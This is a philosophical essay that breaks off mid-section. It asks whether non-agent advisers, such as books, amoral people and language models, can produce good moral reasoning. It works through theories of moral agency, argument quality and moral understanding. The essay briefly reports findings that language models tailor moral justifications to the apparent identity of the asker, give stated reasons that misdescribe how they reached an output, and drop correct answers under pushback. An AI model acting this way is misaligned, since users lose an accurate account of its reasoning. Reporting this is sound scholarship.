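# Moral Reasoning Without Moral Agency: Whether It Can Be Good, and Whether to Prefer Its Judgements

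## What it means to lack moral agency

Moral agents are beings whose actions can be morally right or wrong. Ordinary adults are the standard example, and hurricanes and hammers are the standard counterexamples. People get most of their moral advice from other moral agents, but they also get it from old books, sometimes from people who care nothing for morality, and now from computer programs. Philosophers working in ethics and in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and what could make them true, ask whether such a source can reason well about right and wrong, and whether anyone should ever prefer its judgement to a person's. Much of the recent literature is about artificial intelligence, because programs now answer moral questions in fluent prose, but the problem does not depend on computers.

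Suppose a woman's father is dying in hospital. Her brother died in a road accident this morning, and her father, who doesn't know, keeps asking when he will visit. She has to decide whether to tell him. A wise friend says to her: "You owe the truth to a dying man who asks about his son. If you hide it, you take away his only chance to grieve, and everyone at the bedside has to pretend. You should tell him." An acquaintance with no moral concern at all then gives her the same advice in the same words. He doesn't care whether her father grieves, but he has listened to decent people for forty years and knows how they argue. She finds the same sentences in an old book of advice. Finally, she asks a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers in ordinary language, and it produces the same sentences.

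The four arguments are identical, so if the friend's argument is a good one, the printed one is too. Any difference in how she ought to treat them has to come from the advisers. The friend cares about her and her father, and can go on. If the woman adds that her father's memory is failing, and that he would forget the news within the hour and have to hear it fresh each time, the friend can see that this changes things. The acquaintance might see it as well, and just not mind. The book has nothing further to offer. The program will print a reply, and philosophers disagree about what stands behind it. (A moral agent did write the book, of course, and people wrote the text on which engineers trained the program, so neither argument came from nowhere.)

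A non-agent adviser, as the term is used here, is any source of moral reasons or verdicts that is not a moral agent. The woman can ask whether such an adviser can produce good moral reasoning, whether its verdict (the bare "tell him") deserves her trust, and whether she should ever prefer it to her friend's judgement or her own. Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. An argument can be excellent even if its source is wrong half the time, in which case she should study the argument and ignore the source's opinion. A source could also have an excellent record but offer no arguments, much as a barometer can indicate the weather without explaining it. And she might trust a verdict completely but still think that a decision about her own father is hers to make.

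"Prefer" is ambiguous too. She might only weigh the adviser's reasons, as when she reads the line about everyone acting a part, recognises her own family in it, and counts it in favour of telling him. She might believe that she ought to tell him because the adviser concludes so, even though she cannot see why. She might act on the adviser's verdict while still doubting it, because visiting hours end at eight and she is too tired to think. Or she might let the program decide whether to send the message to the ward, without asking her again. What kind of thing the adviser is hardly seems to matter while she is weighing reasons, since she judges those herself, but it matters a good deal more when she relies on its verdict or lets it decide.

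### Agents and patients

A moral patient is an entity that others can wrong, or that matters morally for its own sake. The dying father is one, and would still be one if he could no longer speak. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, describes patients as recipients and agents as actors, and lists five ways the two classes could relate: they could be separate, overlapping or identical, or either could contain the other. On the common view, every agent is also a patient, infants and many animals are only patients, and toasters and screwdrivers are neither. Semler finds no obvious reason to rule out a pure agent, one that can act rightly or wrongly but cannot be wronged, and leaves the matter open. The woman can leave it open too, because whether an adviser is a patient affects how she should treat the adviser but has little bearing on whether she should take the advice.

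Philosophers use "moral agent" as a term of art, and Semler counts eight meanings they have given it: an entity that others expect to meet moral standards, or one that has moral obligations, is accountable, is open to praise and blame, has moral worth, acts competently in moral matters, is autonomous, or is answerable to others. An entity can have at least some of these properties without having others, so someone who says that the program is not a moral agent may be making any of eight claims. Only the claim about competence is directly about how well the program would advise.

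Philosophers also disagree about method. Some hold that membership of the moral community depends on how people relate to a thing, not on its capacities. Semler replies with the example of a person who warms to a voice on the telephone, takes it for someone with moral standing, and then learns that it was an automated response. She withdraws that standing, and is right to, because she has learnt that the capacities were never there. If one already rejects the relational account, this seems merely to restate the view in favour of capacities, but it fits how people react, and nearly all of the arguments about advisers depend on which capacities they have.

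### The proposed capacities

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, names four capacities as necessary: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.

Moral agency first requires the capacity to act, rather than merely behave. A patch of ice can make a pedestrian slip and hurt his back, but the ice has done nothing wrong because it has not acted. On the standard theory of action, an event is an intentional action if mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way, and ice has no mental states.

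Many animals act in this sense but are not moral agents. A lion that kills a gazelle acts, but it cannot grasp the idea of wrongness. Semler's toddler is closer to being a moral agent. He follows a moral norm by sharing his toys, but only to keep the other children playing with him. If he were rewarded for refusing to share, he would refuse. He lacks moral concepts, and it would be unfair to hold him to what morality demands when he has no grasp of it.

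To be responsive to moral reasons, an agent has to notice the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as counting for or against an action, and be able to change what it does because of them. The agent must also see these reasons as moral. A man who keeps a sexist joke to himself because the women in the room would stop talking to him is responding to a reason of self-interest, not a moral one.

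Moral understanding means grasping why something is right or wrong well enough to explain it and to judge similar new cases. Semler separates it from responsiveness with the case of Huckleberry Finn, who believes that he ought to turn in Jim, an escaped slave, but helps him anyway. Semler discusses the philosopher Arpaly's reading of the novel, which holds that Huck responds to what really makes the act right, despite his explicit beliefs. Semler accepts this but denies that Huck earns moral praise, since Huck does not understand that he is doing right, let alone why. Huck would also be a terrible adviser, because he would tell anyone who asked that the right thing was to turn Jim in. The acquaintance at the hospital is the opposite case, someone who says the right words but has none of the right feeling.

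The philosopher Himma gives an older, shorter list. He reports a general view that two capacities are necessary and together sufficient for moral agency. One is free choice, which requires at least that the agent directly cause its own behaviour. If somebody injects a man with a drug that makes him helplessly angry, the man has not freely chosen what he does next. The other is knowledge of right and wrong, which Himma breaks down into a minimal understanding of concepts such as "good" and "obligatory", a grasp of basic principles, the ability to pick out the facts that make a principle relevant, and the ability to apply it correctly to clear cases. He adds that both capacities presuppose consciousness. Semler denies this, and their disagreement is part of the question of whether moral judgement needs feeling.

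The things Himma lists under knowledge seem to be what a moral adviser needs, and free choice is not among them. A person with no freedom over how he acts could still know which principle applies when a dying man asks after his son.

### Acting wrongly without being responsible

The usual definition of a moral agent combines two conditions that need not both hold: the agent's acts can be wrong, and others can hold the agent responsible for them. Semler therefore distinguishes two types of moral agent. A deontic moral agent is one whose actions can be right or wrong ("deontic" means relating to duty, permission and prohibition). It needs moral concepts and the capacity to act. A responsible moral agent is also accountable for its actions, so that blame can be fitting, and this further requires moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons. Every responsible agent is a deontic agent,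 but Semler argues that some agents are only deontic.

Lennie, in *Of Mice and Men*, has a serious cognitive impairment. He accidentally kills animals and later a woman, and he knows to some extent that he has done something wrong. His acts are wrong, but he is not responsible for them. Semler places children past the toddler stage in the same group, along with psychopaths, assuming that psychopaths know which acts people count as wrong but cannot appreciate the reasons. A few philosophers would add some animals.

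One might object that this is not a separate type of agent, and that a child is just responsible to a small degree. Semler replies that responsibility comes in degrees, unlike being open to moral evaluation. Suppose someone coerces Kanav into stealing a colleague's dog. His act is wrong, but he is not to blame for it. If a single act can be wrong without anyone being responsible for it, there can be agents whose acts are all like that. This last step is the weakest, because Kanav is normally a responsible adult, and perhaps his act counts as wrong only for that reason. Semler answers that exercising a simple capacity would then require having a more sophisticated one, even where the sophisticated one plays no part. That is reasonable, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks an agent must have both capacities or neither.

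People call acts wrong even when there is nobody to teach. They say it is wrong when an imaginary girl named Suzie punches a classmate, and they say the same of acts by psychopaths, whom moral education will not reach. This counts against the reply one might make that calling a child's act wrong is only a way of teaching the child. Semler seems to have much the stronger argument here.

### Agency without a mind

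While all of these accounts consider what happens inside the agent, Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) proposes considering only what the agent does, an approach it calls "mind-less morality". On this account, an agent is anything that is interactive (it changes state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can change state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state). Whether something meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer has chosen to track. Morality is defined as a threshold on those features. For example, an observer of a program that assigns hospital beds might track waiting times and set a maximum wait. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. The account does not require free will, mental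 states or responsibility, and organisations and animals can qualify as well as software.

Floridi and Sanders also want to separate morality from responsibility, citing Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing it. Semler accepts the separation but doubts the example, since Oedipus was plainly capable of responsibility in general. Their deeper disagreement is about action. Semler holds that nothing without mental states acts, and that anyone who redefines moral agency to include software must explain why the concept needed changing. The ice on the pavement does not refute Floridi and Sanders, because ice cannot alter its own rules. But the same worry applies to a sufficiently flexible thermostat, and their three conditions do not obviously answer it.

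*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* raises a different objection, based on the contrast between a user's view of a program and its designer's. When a table that nothing can modify controls the program, the designer can see a difference from human beings that the user cannot. The paper argues that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for what it does. The point also applies to the woman's language model, since she sees its replies change as the conversation goes on, while an engineer may see fixed parameters and a growing input.

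Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines* describes a middle position using a four-step ladder from the philosopher James Moor. The bottom step is anything with ethical consequences, such as a kettle that can burn a hand. The second is machines with good conduct built in, such as a cash machine that dispenses the correct sum without representing honesty. The third is "explicit ethical agents", which represent moral rules or considerations and work out what to do from them. MedEthEx, a program that advises doctors on conflicts between duties such as respecting a patient's autonomy and doing the patient good, is an early and very narrow attempt at this. Moor requires consciousness, intentionality and free will only at the top step.

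If Floridi and Sanders are right, the program in the woman's case may be a moral agent, though the book still is not. Their view would change which advisers count as non-agents, but the woman would still want to know whether the program's advice is any good.

### Who lacks what

| Capacity | Old book | Young child | Psychopath | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional action | Lacks | Has | Has | Disputed; Semler says it lacks this, for want of mental states |
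| Moral concepts | Lacks | A toddler lacks them; an older child has some | Seems to have some | Disputed; Semler is sceptical |
| Responsiveness to moral reasons | Lacks | Still developing | Disputed; Semler thinks it plausible that he lacks this | Disputed; Semler says it lacks this |
| Moral understanding | Lacks | Immature | Disputed; probably weak | Disputed; Semler says it lacks this |
| Free choice | Lacks | Seems to pass Himma's minimum | Seems to pass Himma's minimum | Disputed |
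| Consciousness | Lacks | Has | Has | Disputed; sceptics about machine agency often deny it |
| Type of agent, for Semler | None | Toddler: agent, but not a moral one. Older child: deontic only | Deontic only, if the description is accurate | None |

The evidence for the entries on psychopaths is weak. Semler notes that there are few studies, that few of them include clinical psychopaths, that their findings often conflict, and that nobody knows whether the subjects believe the moral judgements they report. Philosophers partly stipulate what the psychopath in their literature is like, and the acquaintance at the hospital is also partly stipulated.

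The last column is the most contested. Semler thinks that artificial systems could be moral agents in principle but that existing ones are not. Part of the case rests on tests of language models from 2023 and 2024, and is dated because those models are much weaker than the models of 2026. Another part concerns training, in which people rank a model's outputs and engineers adjust the model towards what the raters like. Semler argues that a model that declines to produce something sexist is tracking the raters' preferences, and would have produced sexist text if they had ranked it highly. On this view, the model at best acts in accordance with moral reasons, and does so only by luck.

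This argument is weaker than it seems, because it would apply to people too. A child whose parents praised cruelty might well have grown up cruel, yet nobody concludes that a decent adult with decent parents is merely tracking parental approval. Semler acknowledges the parallel but replies that children come to reflect critically on moral principles, while systems trained on patterns and ratings do not seem able to. The argument therefore depends on whether a model can do something like reflection, and we cannot determine that from its training history alone.

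### Why the missing capacity matters

Semler classes both Lennie and the psychopath as agents who can do wrong but are not responsible for it. Yet nobody would ask Lennie whether to tell a dying man about his son, while a psychopath might give quite a good answer. The woman therefore can't use this class to decide whose argument is worth hearing. She needs to know why the adviser is not responsible. Lennie is not responsible because he understands too little, which also makes his advice poor. The psychopath, as usually described, knows what people count as wrong but is unmoved by it, and it takes a further argument to show that being unmoved makes someone reason badly.

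If moral agency requires moral understanding, as Semler holds for responsible agency, and good moral reasoning requires it too, then anything without understanding lacks both by definition, and nobody has to examine its arguments to reach that conclusion. No such conclusion follows if an adviser lacks only free choice, or only the standing that makes blame appropriate. Himma's drugged man is not responsible for his rage, but he may be right about what the woman should do. Similarly, Brey (2014) allows that some future robots may have capacities for moral deliberation that make them resemble human moral agents, yet lack other features that full agency requires.

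An adviser can do without the capacity to act, but without mental states it may also be unable to reason. If reasoning means moving from some beliefs to others, a program without beliefs does not reason at all, whatever it prints. The old book also has no beliefs and draws no conclusions, yet the argument on its page is still the one that the wise friend gave. A person can therefore deny that the book reasons and still accept that it contains good moral reasoning, provided that the phrase can apply to an argument as well as to whoever makes it.

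## What makes moral reasoning good

"Reasoning" can mean an argument or the activity of working one out. The lines in the old book are reasoning as a product, a set of premises and a conclusion that anyone can copy, translate or check. What the friend did before she spoke is reasoning as a process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* describes this process as active or explicit thinking in which someone, responsibly guided by her own assessment of her reasons, tries to reach a well-supported answer. A book doesn't do this, and people who ask for advice don't always do it either. One of Jean-Paul Sartre's students in occupied Paris asked him whether to stay with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, or leave to join the Free French. *Moral Reasoning* points out that stopping to ask doesn't yet mean the student was reasoning.

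The product of moral reasoning can be good when the process is bad, and vice versa. A man might toss a coin to decide whether to tell his father, then write an excellent argument for whichever option came up. His friend might think very carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion, because a doctor has told her that the father has two days to live when he has two years.

Goddu (2011), in *Is ‘argument’ Subject to the Product/process Ambiguity?*, thinks that theorists should give up this distinction because arguments are not the products of arguing. *The Concept of an Argument* makes the related point that one can consider an argument for a policy even if nobody has ever used that argument. "Product" may therefore be a bad name. But if Goddu is right, that helps the case for the book and the program, since an argument that nobody has ever given has no author whose character could make it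 better or worse.

### The marks of a good argument

The friend appeals to a duty to tell the truth, the father's only chance to grieve, and the pretence at the bedside. This argument is a fair example to examine.

A good moral argument has true premises. The premise "his only chance to grieve" is true if the father has days left and false if the doctors expect him home by Christmas, and the wording alone doesn't show which is the case.

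Good moral reasoning also includes the considerations that matter. The friend found three, and the one about pretending is easy to miss. She left out what the father has said about whether he wants to hear bad news, and how frightened he is likely to be tonight.

Good moral reasoning includes reasons for the weight given to each consideration. The friend doesn't explain why the chance to grieve matters more than a few quiet days. She could have said that he keeps asking, so he isn't having quiet days anyway.

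In good moral reasoning, the premises support the conclusion. A person can owe someone the truth and still have a stronger reason to keep silent, so "you should tell him" follows only if nothing outweighs the duty to tell him. The friend assumes that nothing does, without arguing for it.

Good moral reasoning treats like cases alike. Suppose the police had arrested the brother this morning, and he was alive and well in a cell. If the friend would hide the arrest from a dying man who asks, she needs to point to a difference between the cases, perhaps that the father would have nobody to mourn after an arrest.

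Finally, good moral reasoning includes replies to objections. In those three sentences, the friend doesn't reply to the obvious one, that the news will make the father's last days miserable and there is nothing he can do about it.

As it stands, the argument is decent but thin. It identifies considerations well but covers their weights and possible objections poorly, whoever gives it. The friend can repair it by saying more, but her ability to do so doesn't improve the three sentences she has already said.

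### Whether quality depends on the source

These observations suggest a short argument that good moral reasoning doesn't need a moral agent behind it:

1. Whether a moral argument is good depends on its content.
2. Something that is not a moral agent can produce that content.
3. So something that is not a moral agent can produce a good moral argument.

"Content" has to be read together with the facts of the case, since the same words may be true of one father and false of another. Premise 1 excludes only facts about who is speaking. Not everyone accepts Premise 1. *Towards A Foundation For Argumentation Theory* (2014) lists whether a non-virtuous arguer can give a good argument among the questions that argumentation theorists dispute.

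Moral particularism, a view associated with the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, gives one reason to doubt premise 1. On this view, a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. If a man asks after his son, that is usually a reason to tell him. But if he asks because his memory has gone, and he will ask again in an hour, it may be no reason at all. Someone has to see whether it counts in this case, because no sentence in the argument can establish that. Philosophers in Aristotle's tradition call this ability practical wisdom. Jacobs (2023) holds that it requires fluency with a repertoire of ethical concepts, which allows a person to pick out the features of a situation that matter.

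Sliwa (2017) points out in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that people often know more than they can put into words, which is another reason to think that the page leaves something out. An art historian can recognise a particular shade of blue and still fail to describe it exactly. Before "stalking" came into common use in the early 1990s, a victim might have known well how someone was wronging her but been unable to convey it. The friend may similarly have noticed something in the way the father asks his question and been unable to say what it was.

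All of this seems right, but it doesn't refute premise 1. If the friend's sentences leave out something essential, they leave it out even when she says them. Her judgement makes her more likely to choose the right sentences for this bedside. That is a reason to want someone like her as an adviser, but it isn't a quality of the sentences. Sartre's view of his student is more extreme, since he doubted that reasoning could address such a question at all. If he was right, though, nobody can give a good argument of this kind, and the friend can do no better than the book.

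One objection to Premise 2 is that neither the book nor the program produces any reasoning. They pass on what human authors worked out, and those authors deserve the credit. This is clearly true of the book, if "produce" means "originate". But that doesn't make the argument it contains any worse. A student who copies out Euclid's proof has a good proof, even though he deserves no credit for it.

It is harder to say how far the complaint applies to the program, and *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) offers some evidence on each side. The researchers trained probes, simple detectors that read a property off a model's internal activity, for six kinds of moral concern, such as care versus harm and loyalty versus betrayal. The relationships among the six reflected the statistics of the training text, as one would expect if the model had borrowed its moral outlook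 from its sources. But the model's representation of a dilemma drew only partly on the two concerns in conflict. Most of it was specific to the conflict, and it appeared to represent the tension itself and not a ready-made verdict. This suggests that the model does more than look up what an author once concluded, although it doesn't establish whose reasoning it is.

The friend borrows too. She may have got the line about pretending from a novel or from her mother, but we call the reasoning hers because she can apply it to a case that neither the novelist nor her mother considered. We can test the program the same way. Probably nobody has written about this particular father, whose memory is failing and whose son died that morning, so if the program prints a sound argument that takes account of these details, no author wrote that argument for it.

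A further worry is that borrowed reasoning carries over its sources' mistakes. *Black Box Deployed* (Brophy, 2025) gives the example of a model trained only on text from the American South before the Civil War, which might well condemn Huckleberry Finn for helping Jim escape. Brophy would like models to have "moral imagination", the capacity to go beyond their training data and criticise the norms in it, but admits that this is an aspiration and hard to measure. The worry is a good reason not to rely on such a model's opinions about slavery. But premise 2 requires only that some of what such a source produces is good, and borrowed reasoning isn't always bad.

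The three-step argument therefore seems sound, but its conclusion is weak. A parrot that repeats the friend's words has also produced a good moral argument. Even something that succeeds only once in a thousand attempts "can produce" one, and the woman would surely want a more reliable source.

### Rejecting an argument because of where it came from

Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. The woman would commit it if she recognised her own family in the line about everyone pretending but struck it out because a machine had printed it. She would make the same mistake if she thought the line must be true because a saint wrote it.

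Where a claim comes from does matter when the woman can't check it herself. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) distinguishes moral advice that a person critically assesses from "pure moral testimony", a moral claim that comes without reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat animals". If the adviser says only "tell him", the woman has no reasons to assess, so she can rely only on her own view of the matter and what she knows about the adviser. She can't always check factual premises either. If the adviser adds that dying patients usually guess when their families are hiding a death, she can't verify that from a hospital corridor, and she is right to ask how the adviser would know.

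Omissions are harder to deal with, because she can judge every reason on the page but not the ones left out. If the hospital's lawyers wrote a leaflet on breaking bad news, every sentence in it might be true, and she would still wonder what they had chosen to omit. There are grounds for the same suspicion about language models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on "moral mimicry", in which models adapted their justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. If she seemed religious, a model might give her one set of good considerations, and she would never see the set it would have given somebody else. She should therefore look for what is missing, but this gives her no reason to discount the considerations she has already examined and found sound.

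An adviser's account of how it reached its verdict is another factual claim, and often a doubtful one. Brophy coins the term "sound confabulation" for a language model's justification that is coherent and ethically well reasoned but may not reflect the process that led to the output. Such a justification can be an excellent argument even if it misdescribes that process, and the woman can use it like any other argument.

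Brophy considers the objection that this is "moral fakery", like an actor playing a virtuous man, and accepts the comparison, provided that the actor reliably does what a virtuous man would do. Brophy adds that people also tend to judge by intuition and make up their reasons afterwards. That is a poor defence of the model, because the unreliability of people's explanations of their own thinking doesn't make the model's explanations any more reliable. Their reliability matters if the woman wants to use the program's stated reasons to predict what it will advise next time. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 language models, found that some gave morally sophisticated justifications for much cruder choices.

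### Hills's six abilities

Whoever gives a good argument may not understand it. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills says that to understand why an act is right, a person must correctly judge that it is right and what makes it right, and must also have six abilities. She thinks each ability is necessary and suspects that together they may be enough.

In the hospital case, the conclusion is that the woman should tell her father, and the reasons are that he is dying, he is asking, and he has no other chance to grieve. Hills's list requires a similar case, and we can use the version in which the father's memory is failing. We can suppose that the conclusion in that version is that she should not tell him.

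| Ability | Wise friend | Man with no moral concern | Old book | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why she should tell him | Yes | Yes | No | Prints replies that fit the explanation |
| Explain why in one's own words | Yes | Yes, in phrases he has picked up from others | No; its words never change | Prints paraphrases on request |
| Draw the conclusion from the reasons | Yes | Yes | No; it contains a conclusion but draws none | Prints the conclusion |
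| Draw the right conclusion in the similar case, given the reasons there | Yes | Probably, if he has heard people discuss such cases | No | Disputed; Semler doubts it |
| Give the right explanation, starting from the conclusion | Yes | Yes | No; a reader has to find the page | Prints one; Semler doubts that it shows understanding |
| Give the right explanation in the similar case, starting from the conclusion there | Yes | Probably | No | Disputed; Semler doubts it |

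The acquaintance does rather well, which makes it harder to claim that he is obviously a worse reasoner than the friend. Hills's list is about explaining why an act is right or wrong. In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw finds shortcomings in this picture and proposes a complementary one, on which a person understands how a given fact supports a given action. The acquaintance might lack this understanding. He can explain why the woman should tell her father, but it is less clear that he sees the father's question as a reason to answer it, since he may only know that decent people treat it as one.

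If "follow" and "draw the conclusion" in the list describe only how outputs relate to inputs, experimenters can find out whether a program has all six abilities by giving it enough cases. But Hills also requires the person to judge that the act is right, which a program without beliefs cannot do. A sceptic could therefore accept every row of the table and still deny that the program understands anything. So whether the program understands depends on whether it has beliefs, which is not a specifically moral question.

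Semler thinks existing systems only appear to have the six abilities, and that the appearance is least convincing for the last three. In one 2023 experiment, models that had answered correctly often abandoned their answers when a user pushed back, even when the objection was invalid, though people also abandon correct answers under pressure. In another experiment, models multiplied small numbers almost perfectly but failed completely as the numbers got longer. They had apparently picked up surface regularities, for example that the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the numbers multiplied. Both results are as dated as Semler's other evidence on language models, and neither is about ethics. Still, the multiplication result illustrates well why right answers to familiar questions don't show that someone can answer unfamiliar ones.

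When people give morally appropriate answers (moral performance), we normally explain it by moral competence, which means giving those answers because of the considerations that matter. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns against making the same inference about language models, because their good answers in moral cases do not establish that they have any understanding or concern.

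### Understanding without explanations

Sliwa thinks the abilities Hills lists are the wrong test even for people. Julie, in one of Sliwa's examples, is honest, caring and kind. She does the right thing in every situation because she responds to the features that matter. When someone asks her why, she shrugs and says it's just the right thing to do. She would fail several rows of the table, yet she seems to understand a great deal about right and wrong. Sliwa concludes that Hills conflates having moral understanding with being able to articulate it.

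George Orwell's account of an execution in Burma is a second example. Walking behind the condemned man, Orwell saw him step aside to avoid a puddle and realised for the first time what it means to destroy a healthy, conscious person. The realisation was more like seeing something and involved no reasoning, and it is hard to explain on Hills's account how it could have improved his understanding.

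Sliwa proposes instead that the capacity for moral understanding is the ability to acquire moral knowledge, which includes knowing that an act is wrong and knowing why. People can acquire this knowledge by reasoning, but also through perception, imagination, feeling and first-hand experience. In *Stupid Goodness*, Cullity argues that responding admirably to reasons one can't articulate, much as Julie does, is important but has its limits. The dispute also affects theories of virtue. Croce argues that Linda Zagzebski, whose moral theory starts from exemplars, can't remain neutral on whether virtuous people need to be able to reason about morality, and that her theory fits better with the view that they don't.

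Hills has two main arguments that understanding differs from knowledge. In the first, a school hands out history books that are all badly inaccurate except one, and by luck you get the accurate one. You read that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and conclude that he was evil. Hills says you don't know why he was evil, because you might so easily have had one of the other books, but you do understand why. Sliwa replies with the example of a woman who looks at an apple-shaped box and believes there is a red apple in front of her. There happens to be one hidden inside the box. She has used her eyesight to arrive at a true belief, but she doesn't see the apple. Similarly, you have used your capacity for moral reasoning to arrive at a true belief about Stalin, but it doesn't follow that you understand why he was evil.

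Hills's second argument concerns Eleanor, whose friend Mary has thought a lot about vegetarianism and tells her that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Eleanor believes her. If Mary is right, Hills says, Eleanor now knows why eating meat is wrong. But she doesn't understand why, because she has no idea what to conclude about fish, or about animals that farmers keep in better conditions. On Sliwa's account, Eleanor just knows less than Mary, who knows about the crowded stalls, the poor diet and the separation of animals from their young. Eleanor knows only that the farming is cruel somehow, and she could catch up by talking with Mary enough. Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, agrees that moral understanding is a kind of knowledge, and denies that "grasping" the reasons is an additional mental state.

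Sliwa is convincing about Eleanor, and this is relevant to how much the woman could gain from an adviser. Another of Sliwa's characters, Samir, has a bad feeling about his best friend's new boyfriend. He can see the case for saying so and the risk of hurting his friend, but he can't weigh one against the other. Someone whose moral judgement he trusts tells him that the reasons for honesty are stronger, and Sliwa thinks that Samir then understands both what he should do and why, even though somebody else did the weighing. He can understand this because he already knew so much about the situation. The woman at the hospital also knows a lot about her situation, and might come to understand it with very little help.

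Julie is a harder case, because the woman needs advice, and Sliwa argues that Julie would be good at giving it. If someone asks her how to handle a quarrelsome relative at a family reunion, she asks who else will be there and how the rows usually go, until the person notices an option he had overlooked. This is a believable picture of a good adviser, but it is hard to see how Julie would choose such useful questions if she couldn't connect the features of a case with what to do about it. Making that connection comes close to the third and fourth of Hills's abilities, so Julie may be a better reasoner than she sounds.

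Sliwa's account gives little reason to call the program's moral reasoning good. It doesn't require articulate explanations, which programs are good at giving, and it treats knowledge as a mental state, so anything without mental states has no knowledge. Semler adds that existing systems have no reliable access to the features that make acts wrong. Sliwa also imagines a woman, Sara, who can hardly reach a true moral judgement by herself but generally does right by deferring to reliable advisers. Sliwa argues that Sara must have some moral competence of her own, because she has to recognise kindness and good sense to choose her advisers well. The same applies to the acquaintance, who learnt his arguments from decent people and must have had some way of telling which people were decent.

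### Three grades

Sliwa describes Julie as understanding what to do but having hardly any arguments to offer. A good argument can also exist without any understanding, as it does in the old book. So when people ask whether something is good at moral reasoning, they could be asking about any of three achievements.

The least demanding standard is to contain good reasoning. A source meets it if it contains an argument with most of the marks of a good one, so a book can meet it. The reader still has to find the passage, decide whether it fits her case, and supply whatever the author left out.

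A source generates good reasoning if it responds to descriptions of cases that are new to it with good arguments for those cases, and does so too often for luck to explain. This requires some process that is sensitive to the details of each case, but it doesn't obviously require beliefs or an interest in the outcome. The acquaintance can probably do it. Experiments are needed to find out how well the program can.

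Someone understands the reasoning when they reach the conclusion because they grasp what makes it right, as the friend does. That grasp may consist of the abilities Hills describes or enough of the knowledge Sliwa describes. The grades aren't strictly cumulative, because Julie has the third and perhaps not the second.

The woman can partly test for the second grade by changing the details of the case. If she adds that her father's memory is failing, the adviser should change the advice or at least explain why it stays the same, but adding that his bed is next to the window should make no difference. Testing for understanding is much harder, because the acquaintance has had forty years of practice at giving the answers the friend would give.

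## Whether moral judgement needs feeling or motivation

The acquaintance at the hospital gives the same reasons and reaches the same conclusion as the friend, but he has never told anyone a painful truth because it was the right thing to do, and he doesn't intend to. Perhaps he isn't making a moral judgement at all. A man who recites a prayer from a religion he doesn't follow isn't praying, even if he gets every word right. If the acquaintance is doing something similar, he has no moral opinion for the woman to consult, even if his argument is good.

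The worry rests on a short argument about motivation:

1. Whoever sincerely judges that an act is right has at least some motivation to do it.
2. The acquaintance has no motivation to do what he calls right.
3. So the acquaintance does not sincerely judge that any act is right.

The same argument applies to the book, and to the program if it has no motives. Premise 1 is motivational internalism, and philosophers who deny it are called externalists. Internalists require very little motivation. On their view, a son who stays at home because hospitals frighten him can still judge that he ought to visit his father, as long as he feels some pull to go.

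*Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011) defines internalism in terms of a person's judgements about what she herself ought to do. Advisers mostly judge what somebody else ought to do, and the friend can think that the woman should tell her father without feeling any urge to tell him herself. Internalism therefore affects advice only indirectly. If the acquaintance never judges his own actions morally, he presumably lacks the concept of rightness, and so can't apply it to the woman's actions either.

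### Smith's case for internalism

If someone insists that eating meat is wrong and then orders a steak without hesitation, we wonder whether she meant it. The philosopher Michael Smith builds on reactions like this in *The Moral Problem* (1994). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) illustrates his main argument with Jones, who protests outside an abortion clinic. When Thomson convinces her that abortion is permissible, we expect her to stop protesting. In good and strong-willed people, motivation reliably changes when moral opinion does, and Smith thinks the best explanation is that motivation comes with the content of the opinion.

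Externalists have to explain the same pattern by adding a separate desire. Smith argues that this could only be a desire to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be, and he calls such a desire a fetish. A good daughter cares about her father's grief for his sake, not merely because she wants to do the right thing.

The philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replies that a desire to be moral needn't crowd out other concerns. It might first lead the daughter from judging that she should comfort her father to wanting to comfort him, and she could then go on wanting this without help from the desire to be moral. This seems right, and it makes the charge of "fetish" much weaker. Smith's argument is also about good people, so it gives only indirect grounds for saying that a man who isn't good, and whose motives don't follow his stated opinions, has no moral opinions.

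Smith's version of internalism is weaker than premise 1. He has to allow for depression and weakness of will, so he holds that someone who judges an act right will either have some motivation to do it or be practically irrational. On his account, to judge an act right is roughly to believe that one would want oneself to do it if one were fully rational, so a person who believes this and feels no motivation to do it is failing by her own standards. If we replace premise 1 with this version, the conclusion no longer follows. The acquaintance might make genuine moral judgements and be irrational in ignoring them. That irrationality would make him a poor model for how to live, but it needn't make his advice worse.

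The philosopher Adina Roskies thinks the retreat weakens the internalists' position even more. If "practically rational" just means being disposed to want what one judges best, then the claim that practically rational people want what they judge best is true by definition, and we learn nothing about moral judgement from it. Internalists need an independent account of rationality on which indifference to morality counts as a mistake, and externalists deny that there is one.

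### Moral words in inverted commas

An amoralist is a person who seems to make moral judgements but is wholly indifferent to them. R. M. Hare suggested in the 1950s that such people use moral words in inverted commas. On this view, when the acquaintance says that telling the father is right, he means that it is the sort of thing decent people call right. He is reporting a custom, much as an atheist might explain that eating a certain food is a sin.

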